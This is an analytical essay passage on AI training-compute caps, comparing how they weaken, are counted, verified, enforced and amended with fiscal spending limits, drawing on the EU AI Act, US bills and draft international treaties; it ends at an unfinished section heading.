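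Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. The main one is the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They estimate that the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 per cent of the gains they could trace, measured on a logarithmic scale. However, their largest model had 29 million parameters, and they had to extrapolate to runs thousands of times larger.

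Much of the measured progress may have come from using the same few ideas in bigger runs. If so, a developer held at 10^25 FLOP would get the gains those ideas offer at that scale once, but not the larger gains that require bigger runs. The formula would then overstate how fast the cap weakens.

Catch-up rates could also overstate how fast a fixed cap weakens, because developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Under a worldwide cap, nobody could lawfully train a new model above the limit to distil from. Developers could still use models trained before the cap, though, so catch-up rates may be a fair guide to the first few years of a cap set below the largest existing models.

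Other omissions make the formula overstate how well the cap holds. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, but developers also improve models afterwards. Epoch AI's survey cites an estimate that individual post-training methods have improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Whether a cap restrains this work depends on which operations it counts.

A cap on training also does not limit the compute used when people run a model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that, on some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with roughly ten times the training compute. Each answer costs more, which is why the smaller Qwen model is the more expensive one to run. A developer held back by a training cap would have good reason to use more compute for answering.

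### Spending limits usually drift the other way

A spending limit fixed in dollars normally becomes stricter if the legislature doesn't amend it. Suppose a law caps spending at $100 billion, prices rise by 2.5 per cent a year and the economy grows by 2 per cent a year after inflation. After five years, the $100 billion buys what $88 billion bought at the start. As a share of the economy, the limit has shrunk by about a fifth.

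People who want to spend more therefore have to ask for a vote, and they often get one, as the frequent increases in the American debt limit show. Those who want a strict limit can simply block the bill. Under a compute cap, the people who want to keep the original level of protection need the vote, and their opponents can wait. (Spending limits tied to prices or national output, such as the Gann limit and the EU's deficit limit, avoid the problem.)

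A compute cap also drifts much further than a spending limit. Over five years, the spending limit in the example loses about 20 per cent of its value relative to the economy, whereas a compute cap that loosens by a factor of 3 each year becomes 243 times looser.

A compute cap might therefore stay in the law longer than a spending limit. Congress raised the 2011 spending caps four times because they had become painful. Unless foreign rivals are pulling ahead, developers who can build better models every year under the same compute cap have less reason to demand its repeal, so its survival would be poor evidence that it still works.

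### Tests written in dollars

Some AI bills measure training by its cost. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to be able to suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would cover a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing U.S. cloud computing prices, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security.

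The bill does not forbid any training run, and it applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. But a drafter could easily use the same $100 million test as a cap, which would weaken faster than a limit in FLOP. Both limits weaken as better methods achieve more with each operation, and a dollar cap also weakens as better chips let each dollar buy more operations.

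*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If, as a round number, a dollar of cloud computing buys 10^18 operations today, $100 million buys 10^26.

| | After five years |
|---|---|
| Operations that $100 million buys | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| What a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP allows, in starting-year FLOP (a = 3) | 2.4 × 10^28 |
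| What a fixed cap of $100 million allows, in starting-year FLOP (a = 3) | 9.0 × 10^28 |
| Dollar cap that would keep the allowed capability constant | about $111,000 |

Cloud prices don't follow the cost of chips exactly. A chip shortage could raise cloud prices and make the test stricter for a while, even though the models hadn't changed. Over five years, though, the trend in hardware would probably matter more.

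Adjusting the dollar figure for inflation, as many laws do, would weaken the limit further. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 used a $100 million threshold alongside a compute threshold and would have raised the dollar amount each year with consumer prices.

The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this problem by requiring the Secretary to update the definition of a covered system within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary must take account of the systems' capabilities, national security and the burden on small businesses, factors that could justify a lower figure or a higher one. But an official who has to revisit the number each year will at least notice that it has become outdated.

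### Why making every change hard favours loosening

Developers will want the cap to rise. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. On that trend, a company that needs 10^25 FLOP for its best model today would want 3.1 × 10^28 in five years. But if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a cap of 10^25 would have to fall to 4.1 × 10^22 over the same period to keep its original protection. The cap developers want would then be about 760,000 times the cap needed.

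A legislature might respond by making the cap very hard to change in either direction. Suppose a binding Senate rule requires 67 votes to raise or lower a cap of 10^25. If a is 3, then after two years the cap allows what 9 × 10^25 would have allowed at the start. Sixty senators want to lower the cap to restore its original strength, but they are seven votes short. Any 34 senators can therefore let the cap become nine times looser by blocking amendments, even though writing the same loosening into law would take 67 votes.

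Requiring the same majority to raise or lower a compute cap favors those who want a looser limit, because a fixed cap becomes less strict over time. They can get much of what they want by blocking all changes. Requiring a smaller majority to lower the number than to raise it would correct this.

### How much a cap still slows progress

A cap can be worth having even if it weakens every year. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues in 2025, the best models have improved by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that if training compute stayed constant, better methods would still add about 0.3 points a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). By their central figures, a cap that froze training compute would cut the pace of improvement by almost half.

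A cap set below the largest existing runs would add time. At a factor of 3 a year, developers working under a cap a hundred times lower than those runs would need 4.2 years to regain the capability they had already reached. That would fall to 2.6 years at a factor of 6, and to about 20 months at MIRI's median catch-up rate of 16.

The delay could be longer if a cap also slows the discovery of better methods. Gundlach and colleagues argue that regulatory limits on compute may do this, because some ideas show their value only in large experiments. A laboratory that cannot run those experiments may never learn that the ideas work.

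This argument is less convincing for improvements in data. Patel and Han found that better data had saved more compute than better model designs, and researchers can use small models to test many ways of filtering text. Ho notes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is probably the reason. A cap would not restrict most work on data.

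Scher and colleagues accept that capabilities would keep rising under their 10^24 cap, so their draft treaty would also prohibit research on AI algorithms that advances towards superintelligence. Governments would check compliance through methods including interviews and whistleblowers. If that worked, a would fall and the cap would stay effective for longer. If a fell to 1.2 per year, for example, the cap would become only 2.5 times looser in five years.

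A ban on research into training efficiency would be much harder to define than a limit on compute. A group that studies how to train models with less compute may want to reduce its electricity bill, but its results would also help someone build a more dangerous model under the cap. If most of the efficiency gains come from data, the ban would also have to cover people who select and clean text, many of whom would not consider their work AI research.

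## How enforcing a compute limit differs from enforcing a spending limit

A spending limit binds the state that made it. A breach shows up in the state's own accounts, but the legislature that would have to punish it has often caused it. A compute cap mostly binds companies and foreign states. A government can prosecute a domestic company far more readily than it can punish itself, but it first has to find out how the company used its chips in a data center the government does not run.

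### How a state polices its own spending

The US Constitution bars the Treasury from paying out money without an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit a stated sum for a stated purpose. The White House budget office then releases the money in instalments. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit more than the appropriation or the instalment provides, or to commit money before Congress has granted it. An agency with $100 million for the year therefore breaks the law when it signs contracts for $101 million, even if the last bill arrives much later.

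The head of the agency must report a violation of the Antideficiency Act to the president and Congress. The officials responsible can lose pay or their jobs. A knowing and wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison, though prosecutors have apparently never won a conviction. The Act does not restrain Congress, which can give an agency more money after a breach, just as it can cancel the automatic cuts that its own budget laws require.

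Auditors usually examine spending after the money has gone, but a payment normally leaves records with the Treasury, the agency and the recipient. Those records can be poor. The US Defense Department failed its first seven annual audits, from 2018 to 2024. In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be about 12.5 per cent of national output, up from the 3.7 per cent forecast that spring. Even so, a state that discovers it has overspent can make up the money later, as the Swiss and German debt brakes require.

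### Creative accounting

A government near its spending limit can save money, break the limit openly or make the figures look better. Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti, an economist then at the International Monetary Fund, modelled this choice in *Good, Bad or Ugly?* (2004). In his model, a limit produces a mixture of real savings and creative accounting, which depends on how badly an open breach would damage the government's reputation and how risky the accounting tricks are. Tricks are riskier when the budget is transparent, because outsiders are more likely to notice them.

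In a simplified version, suppose a deficit is 12 billion over its limit. Real savings of *r* billion lose the government r²/2 in support, and tricks worth *c* billion lose it kc²/2, where *k* is higher when the budget is more transparent. The government closes the gap with the least loss of support when r = kc.

| Transparency (k) | Tricks (bn) | Real savings (bn) | Total cost to the government |
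|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 54 |

If the penalty for an open breach is 40, the government will comply in the first two cases and break the limit in the third. Transparency therefore leads to real savings only if the penalty is high enough.

In 2006, Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff found that European Union governments subject to the deficit rules had turned to transactions that add to debt without appearing in the deficit, especially during recessions.

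Germany's Federal Court of Auditors documented a large example in 2023. It counted 29 special funds outside the main federal budget, with a combined volume of about 869 billion euros. That year's budget showed new borrowing of 45.6 billion euros, but the special funds were due to run a combined deficit of 147.2 billion, which made total borrowing more than four times the published figure. Parliament had approved the funds, and the constitution expressly allowed the one for the armed forces. The auditors could publish the total but had no power to stop the borrowing.

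A developer close to a compute cap can similarly train a smaller model, break the law, or describe its work so that fewer operations count.

### Two ways to count operations

An inspector can estimate training compute from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. The other method uses the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token. It needs no information about the chips, but the inspector has to know the model's size and the amount of training text, which normally only the developer can supply. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the EU's Joint Research Centre published, covers both methods and notes that compute is hard to estimate for complex designs and that standard methods are needed.

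Estimates of training compute depend heavily on the utilisation figure used. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training models for "sovereign AI", estimates that its larger model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The developers measured utilisation while training a smaller model and applied those values to the larger one. Assuming 30 per cent utilisation throughout would have given about 2.1 × 10^23, and assuming that the chips always ran at peak speed would have given 7.1 × 10^23. All three figures are far below the EU's reporting threshold of 10^25, so the choice made no legal difference. Under a legal cap of 4 × 10^23, the run would have been within the limit on the 30 per cent assumption and over it on the other two estimates.

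Inspectors can also use one method to check the other, much as an auditor compares a company's invoices with its bank statements. Suppose a developer declares a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, which comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Its site logs show that 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation, which comes to about 10^25 FLOP. The developer would have to explain the undeclared 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which it might have used for test runs, generating training data or training a second model.

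### What counts under the EU's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed official counting rules so far. They explain how to apply the AI Act's broad definition of training compute. If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic text and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible.

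When counting training compute, the European Commission leaves out safety tests, failed experiments whose only benefit is what staff learn from them, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs help train a smaller one. These exclusions make sense for a reporting duty, but some would create odd incentives under a cap. For example, a developer could lower its count by publishing its synthetic data.

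No spending law allows an agency to be 30 per cent wrong about what it spent, but companies may estimate their training compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A company that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. To be sure of staying under a cap of 10^25, it would have to report no more than about 7.7 × 10^24. The drafters of a cap would need to specify whether it applies to the central estimate or the upper end of the range.

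A compute cap also has to account for later changes to a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Further work by the original developer doesn't create a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines. If a cap applied only to each company's own contribution, several companies could in turn add large amounts of training to the same model, so the cap would have to cover all the training a model had received, whoever did it.

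### Why the number format matters

Chips can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Developers can do much of their training with shorter numbers with little loss of quality.

If a law treated an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit could perform twice as many operations under the same cap. The EU's guidelines avoid this by giving every operation the same weight. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is stricter, because it counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to the number of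 bits, 10^24 operations in 8-bit format count as 10^24, while 10^24 operations in 32-bit format count as 2 × 10^24.

A dollar is the same unit in every account, whereas computing operations can differ in how many bits they use. Governments still argue about which dollars belong in the budget.

### Layers of verification

The draft treaty does not rely on any single source of information. Its main layers are these:

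- Each country gives an international technical body a register of all clusters larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available. It updates the register every 90 days. Broken chips stay on it until the body has certified their destruction.
- These clusters stay in declared sites, where inspectors can use cameras and measure electricity use and network traffic. They can also rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. If they still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.
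- Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer hands over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- A country that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection. If the treaty's Executive Council agrees, the host country must grant access within 24 hours.
- Employees and others who report violations receive protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum. Confidentiality agreements cannot prevent them from reporting.

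The Executive Council decides by consensus and initially consists of the United States and China, so either could veto a challenge inspection of its own territory. A government that wanted to break the cap would probably do so at a sensitive site, such as a military data centre, where the treaty allows less physical access and relies on more automated checks.

Future chips could automate some of the record-keeping. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor beside each AI chip, which would attach a verifiable "receipt" to every intermediate result. Adding up the receipts would give the total number of operations that went into a finished model. This would be the closest equivalent to a Treasury ledger for compute, but according to the draft treaty's commentary, secure on-chip mechanisms of this general kind are two to five years of development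 away.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks and assess how well existing proposals accomplish them. They expect inspectors to be able to control chips at declared sites, because an inspector who cannot verify the work can have the power cut. They also think governments can track new chips, since one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, three make the high-bandwidth memory, and one fabricates almost all the advanced processors.

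The weak point is finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more if nobody tries to hide them. Smaller ones look much like other commercial buildings.

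The 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source study, and intelligence agencies may well do better. The taxonomy also assesses only technical feasibility. It leaves open what governments should do after finding a violation and how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### What a small cluster can do

At the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips, a cluster of H100s using 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. It would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the cap of 10^24 FLOP in two years. With 16-bit numbers, both would take twice as long.

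The next table extends the calculation to larger clusters, assuming that they work just as efficiently.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

An undeclared cluster of 16 chips could therefore complete runs that require approval without getting it, but it could not practically exceed the cap. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in under two weeks, and satellites might well miss a site of that size. With a cap of 10^25, the same site would need almost four months, which gives inspectors and whistleblowers more time. A lower cap thus requires better detection, and it needs to be lowered further as training methods improve.

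The draft treaty's dispute procedure is fast by diplomatic standards, giving a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. But in five days, 10,000 chips could do more than four times the training that the cap allows.

### Why permission has to come before the run

A government that overspends by 10 billion one year can save 10 billion the next, which returns its debt to where it would have been, apart from the interest. A developer that trains a model with three times the permitted compute can't make up for it by training a smaller one the next year, because the first model still exists as a file. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has a copy can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

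Spending laws also sometimes govern actions that money cannot reverse. In 2014 the US Defense Department transferred five Taliban detainees from Guantánamo Bay to Qatar in exchange for an American soldier, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that an appropriations law required. After the transfer, the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that the department had violated the Antideficiency Act by spending $988,400 on it.

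An audit after training would come too late, because a regulator that objected then would have to control every copy of the model. Refusing an application before training only causes the developer some delay. A compute cap therefore needs an approval procedure that ends before training starts, with monitoring to confirm that the run matches the application.

The same reasoning counts against retroactive waivers, which make an unlawful run lawful afterwards. Suppose an unlawful run costs $100 million and produces a model worth $500 million to its developer. The regulator is certain to discover the run and, unless it grants a waiver, will delete the model and fine the developer $100 million. With no chance of a waiver, the developer would lose $200 million, so it obeys the cap. If it thinks the chance of a waiver is more than one in three, it does better on average to break the cap and then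 ask for one. The chance may be quite high, since refusing would mean destroying a valuable model that customers or the armed forces may want.

The draft treaty has a small loophole of this kind. A country that discovers an unlawful run must halt and report it, but the technical body may then allow the run to resume. A safer rule would give inspectors custody of the partly trained model and treat any request to continue as a new application.

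An engineer who reports an unlawful run, or a company that confesses early, could still receive a lower penalty, which would help inspectors find runs they had missed. This leniency gives nobody a reason to start an unlawful run as long as the company cannot keep the resulting model.

### Partial remedies after a breach

Governments have some power over a finished model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The European Commission can require a company to withdraw a model from the market, and from August 2026 it can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If the model has never left the developer's servers, a court could order the company to shut down access and hand over the weights (the trained parameters).

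These remedies work best when the breach is discovered early and the company has kept the weights secure. They do little once someone has stolen or published the weights. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. For those models, the draft treaty restricts only further training, on the premise that governments can't stop people from using them. A deletion order also can't remove what the staff learned from the run, or any text from the model that others have used for training.

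A compute limit is harder to enforce against foreign states, because no court can send officers to collect the weights. The draft treaty begins with closer monitoring and sanctions, and permits sabotage or military strikes against the hardware as a last resort. Destroying a data centre would stop a run in progress, but it would not destroy copies of a finished model stored elsewhere.

| | Spending limit | Compute cap on a domestic company | Compute cap on a foreign state |
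|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | the government and legislature that made the limit | developers and owners of data centres | governments, including their armed forces |
| What officials count | money committed, spent or borrowed | operations, estimated from hardware or model size | the same, plus chips that may be undeclared |
| Who keeps the records | the treasury and agencies | the company | the foreign state and companies under its control |
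| When a breach becomes visible | usually within months, through accounts and audits | before or during the run if monitoring works | possibly only after the run, or never |
| What remains possible afterwards | later savings, repayment or a new law | fines, prison, custody or deletion of the model | sanctions or force, with no certainty about copies |

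## Who may change the number in a compute limit

Better training methods let developers train more capable models under the same compute cap every year, so if a cap is meant to last, someone needs the power to lower it. Whoever can lower the cap can often raise it too. Most existing rules for changing a compute figure apply to reporting thresholds, but two draft treaties include such rules for caps. Both set the cap at 10^24 FLOP. Miotti (2023) proposed the first in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote the second.

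| Text | What follows above the figure | Figure (FLOP) | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | federal testing | 10^26 | Congress and the president |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | safety and transparency duties | 10^26 | the state legislature and governor |
| EU AI Act | notification and evaluation | 10^25 | the European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
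| FRONTIER Act | safety and transparency duties | 10^26 | an official in the Commerce Department, upwards only |
| Miotti's treaty | prohibition | 10^24 | an international agency that does not yet exist |
| MIRI's treaty | prohibition | 10^24 | the head of a technical body for 30 days, then the United States and China together |

A limit may also depend on more than one number. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues has four: a cap and a licensing threshold for total compute, and a cap and a licensing threshold for processing speed. If an amendment rule protected only the cap on total compute, an agency could still raise the cap on speed from 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s. A developer could then reach 10^27 FLOP in under four months instead of about three years, even though the better-known cap on total compute had not changed.

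### Legislatures that keep the decision

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the systems that need testing. The definition would take effect only once "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law". Like an ordinary bill, a joint resolution needs the approval of both houses and the president's signature, and the Act does not exempt it from the filibuster. The Secretary would therefore have no more power to change the definition than any senator has by introducing a bill.

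The power covers the whole definition, so the Secretary could propose replacing the compute figure with a test of what a system can do. The Secretary must also send Congress a yearly plan that accounts for improvements in training methods. Congress would be well informed but would not have to vote. The testing programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP at the end of that period would match one that needed about 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the start.

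California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, divides the work similarly. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the law's definitions, but the legislature may ignore the advice.

The state's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have gone further. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, traces how the bill's definition changed. The final version set the compute threshold at 10^26 until 2027, after which a state agency could set a new one. But a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and only a new statute could have changed that test, so the agency could not have covered a $90 million model by lowering the compute threshold.

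An earlier draft of Senate Bill 1047 covered any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024, so nobody would have had to amend the definition as methods improved. But nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, so developers would have had to guess whether the law applied. Such guesswork is a problem for a reporting duty and a much more serious one for a cap that carries a prison sentence.

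### The European Commission's power to amend

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a measure that amends parts of a law under a power the law itself grants. Article 51(3) tells the Commission to do so when developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" make it necessary. Article 97 sets the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the new figure.
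2. It notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote.
3. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
4. If neither objects, the new figure takes effect.

Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Council needs a qualified majority to object. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power, which lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

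The Commission does not appear to have changed the number. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI when people run it, still listed 10^25 as the figure in force in September 2026. The reasons to lower the figure and the reasons to raise it probably offset each other. Better methods are a reason to lower it. But developers have trained more and more models above it, which is a reason to raise it if the Commission wants to watch only a few. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities justify this, which limits the harm an outdated figure can do.

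*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) calls for regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly and cites the Commission's power as an example. But the paper proposes a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and the European procedure suits a cap less well than a notification threshold. Under that procedure, a change takes effect unless it is blocked, whether it raises or lowers the number. A Commission under pressure from industry could therefore raise a cap, and opponents would have a few months to find the 361 votes in Parliament needed to stop it. EU law also reserves the "essential elements" of a policy for full legislation. A court might well accept that a notification threshold is a detail, but it might not accept this for a cap, because the number in a cap determines which training is legal.

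### How far Congress can delegate

An American agency could change the number faster than Congress could, but the process would still be slow. The agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer them and then wait at least 30 days before the change takes effect. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, this takes from several months to several years, and a White House review of important rules usually adds several more months. If efficiency triples each year, a cap becomes nine times looser during a two-year rulemaking.

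Agencies can skip rulemaking steps when they have good cause. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual waiting period for a rule against selling certain AI chips to China. Congress can also write a shorter process into the statute or set a deadline for the new rule.

Courts may be a bigger obstacle than timing. Until the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The paper illustrates the change with a 2010 rule in which the Energy Department decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The department won in 2011 because its reading was reasonable. Today, a court would decide for itself which reading was better. A compute law that banned "training" above 10^26 FLOP without defining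 the word would lead to the same kind of dispute, for instance over whether generating synthetic data counts as training.

Congress can easily solve this problem by expressly telling an agency to define the terms, which *Loper Bright* leaves room for. It could use the wording of President Biden's 2023 order, which instructed the Commerce Department to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for reporting.

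Under the major questions doctrine, even an agency with a broad instruction needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. The paper describes a hypothetical licensing law under which an agency has used a compute threshold for ten years. Someone then develops a kind of AI that needs very little compute, and the agency adds a test of capabilities to cover it. A sceptical court could hold that Congress had authorised the agency to update the threshold but had not clearly authorised it to license a new industry.

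The Constitution also forbids Congress to hand over its lawmaking power, but the Supreme Court has struck down legislation under this nondelegation doctrine in only two cases, both in 1935. Congress need only give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Some justices want a stricter test, but in June 2025 the Court voted six to three to uphold a telephone subsidy programme against a nondelegation challenge.

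Exceeding a cap, unlike breaking a reporting rule, would probably be a crime, so an agency that set the cap would be deciding what people can be imprisoned for. The closest precedent, *Touby v. United States* (1991), favours the agency. The Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug, without the usual procedure, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. Congress could give an agency similar guidance by telling it to keep the cap at whatever level prevents models more capable than those trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026. The standard comes from the early draft of Senate Bill 1047, but the agency would turn it into a definite number for developers to obey.

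The model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would also have let an agency, in this case a new federal one, revise the compute figures. Giving one agency this job makes it an obvious target for lobbying, but the public would know who was responsible for the figures.

### Yearly reviews in Miotti's treaty

Article III of Miotti's treaty requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap (the "Moratorium Threshold"). The article states that dangerous systems "will require fewer computing resources over time", and the treaty's summary says that the thresholds will have to come down. Article VI makes an international agency responsible for adjusting them. The agency could also lift the cap if it found compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

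The treaty would only commit the parties to negotiate the creation of this agency in good faith, with no deadline. Until the agency existed, they would have only the yearly conference, and neither Article III nor Article X, which also deals with conferences, provides a voting rule. If the parties followed custom and decided by consensus, any one of them could block a change to the number.

The level of a cap is hard to settle even when people expect it to fall. Scher and colleagues chose the same 10^24 two years later, although if efficiency tripled each year, that cap would by then have allowed about nine times as much effective compute. Miotti's 2025 plan sets a cap a thousand times higher than his first one and also limits computing speed.

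### The thirty-day rule in MIRI's treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* divides the decision between its technical body and the Executive Council, on which only the United States and China sit at first. Article IV lets the technical body change the compute thresholds, and Article III sets out how:

1. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, proposes a new figure.
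2. If the change is time-sensitive and "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General may put it into effect at once.
3. The change lasts for thirty days.
4. To last longer it needs the Executive Council's approval, and each member has a veto.
5. Without that approval, the old figure returns.

Suppose a laboratory discovers a method that cuts the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds. The Director-General lowers the cap the same day from 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^23. China and the United States then have a month to examine the evidence. If either refuses the change, the cap returns to 10^24 FLOP, which is now enough to reach capabilities that used to take 3 × 10^24.

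This is much faster than any of the procedures for reporting thresholds. Scher and colleagues also argue that an agreement is more flexible when few parties have to approve changes to it. That advantage would shrink if the council grew, as they expect it might. If each member independently had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a necessary cut, both members of a two-member council would approve it 64 per cent of the time, but all five members of a larger one would do so only 33 per cent of the time.

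The text leaves some gaps. Article III gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. If that veto applies from the first day, a government could block a change before the month ends. The article also doesn't stop the Director-General from reissuing the same change on day 31. The rule covers "changes", so the Director-General could also use it to raise the cap, perhaps because a threatened government wanted a larger model for its defence. In the 30 days before the increase lapsed, a data centre working at 10^19 FLOP/s could complete about 26 training runs of 10^24 FLOP. Restricting the emergency power to reductions would remove this danger.

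The Director-General might also hesitate to use the power. The council appoints the Director-General by consensus for four years and can renew the appointment once, so someone who wants a second term has good reason not to surprise either government.

### Whether a veto protects the cap

Requiring both governments to agree makes the cap hard to raise. Developers who persuaded the American government to raise it would still need China's agreement, and a new American president could not loosen the cap alone without leaving the treaty or breaking it. This is a large advantage if the treaty's drafters fear an irreversible mistake.

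The same veto lets a government that wants a looser cap refuse each permanent reduction, or approve it only in return for something else. The country with the best unpublished methods would have the most to gain from a looser cap, because it could get the most out of every permitted operation.

MIRI's answer is for the treaty to ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for the ban. First, steady progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Second, progress can jump with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. Third, researchers might find an approach other than today's deep learning that needs so much less compute that a cap would hardly matter.

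The ban would delay developers considerably if it worked. MIRI's cap is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025. If training efficiency tripled each year, developers under the cap could match that model after one year. If the ban reduced the yearly gain to a factor of 1.2, they would need six years.

A whitelist supports the ban. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques that the technical body has approved, and this requirement covers methods for selecting and generating data. If the two governments can't agree on a new technique, it stays off the list. This rule therefore stays strict in a deadlock, unlike the cap, which can loosen. For declared runs, the veto is much less of a problem than it first appears.

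Improvements in training methods remain a problem for hidden clusters. If methods improved threefold each year despite the research ban, the limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites would have to fall to about 5 after one year and to fewer than 2 after two years to give the same protection. The Director-General can lower the limit for thirty days, but then either government can restore the old one. The same rule applies to changes in which research is banned. Either government could therefore block both a tighter limit on hidden clusters and an extension of the ban to the research that made it necessary.

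Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make it easier to monitor. But they concede that a few researchers with common hardware could work on a new approach without attracting much attention.

### Orders that stop a particular model

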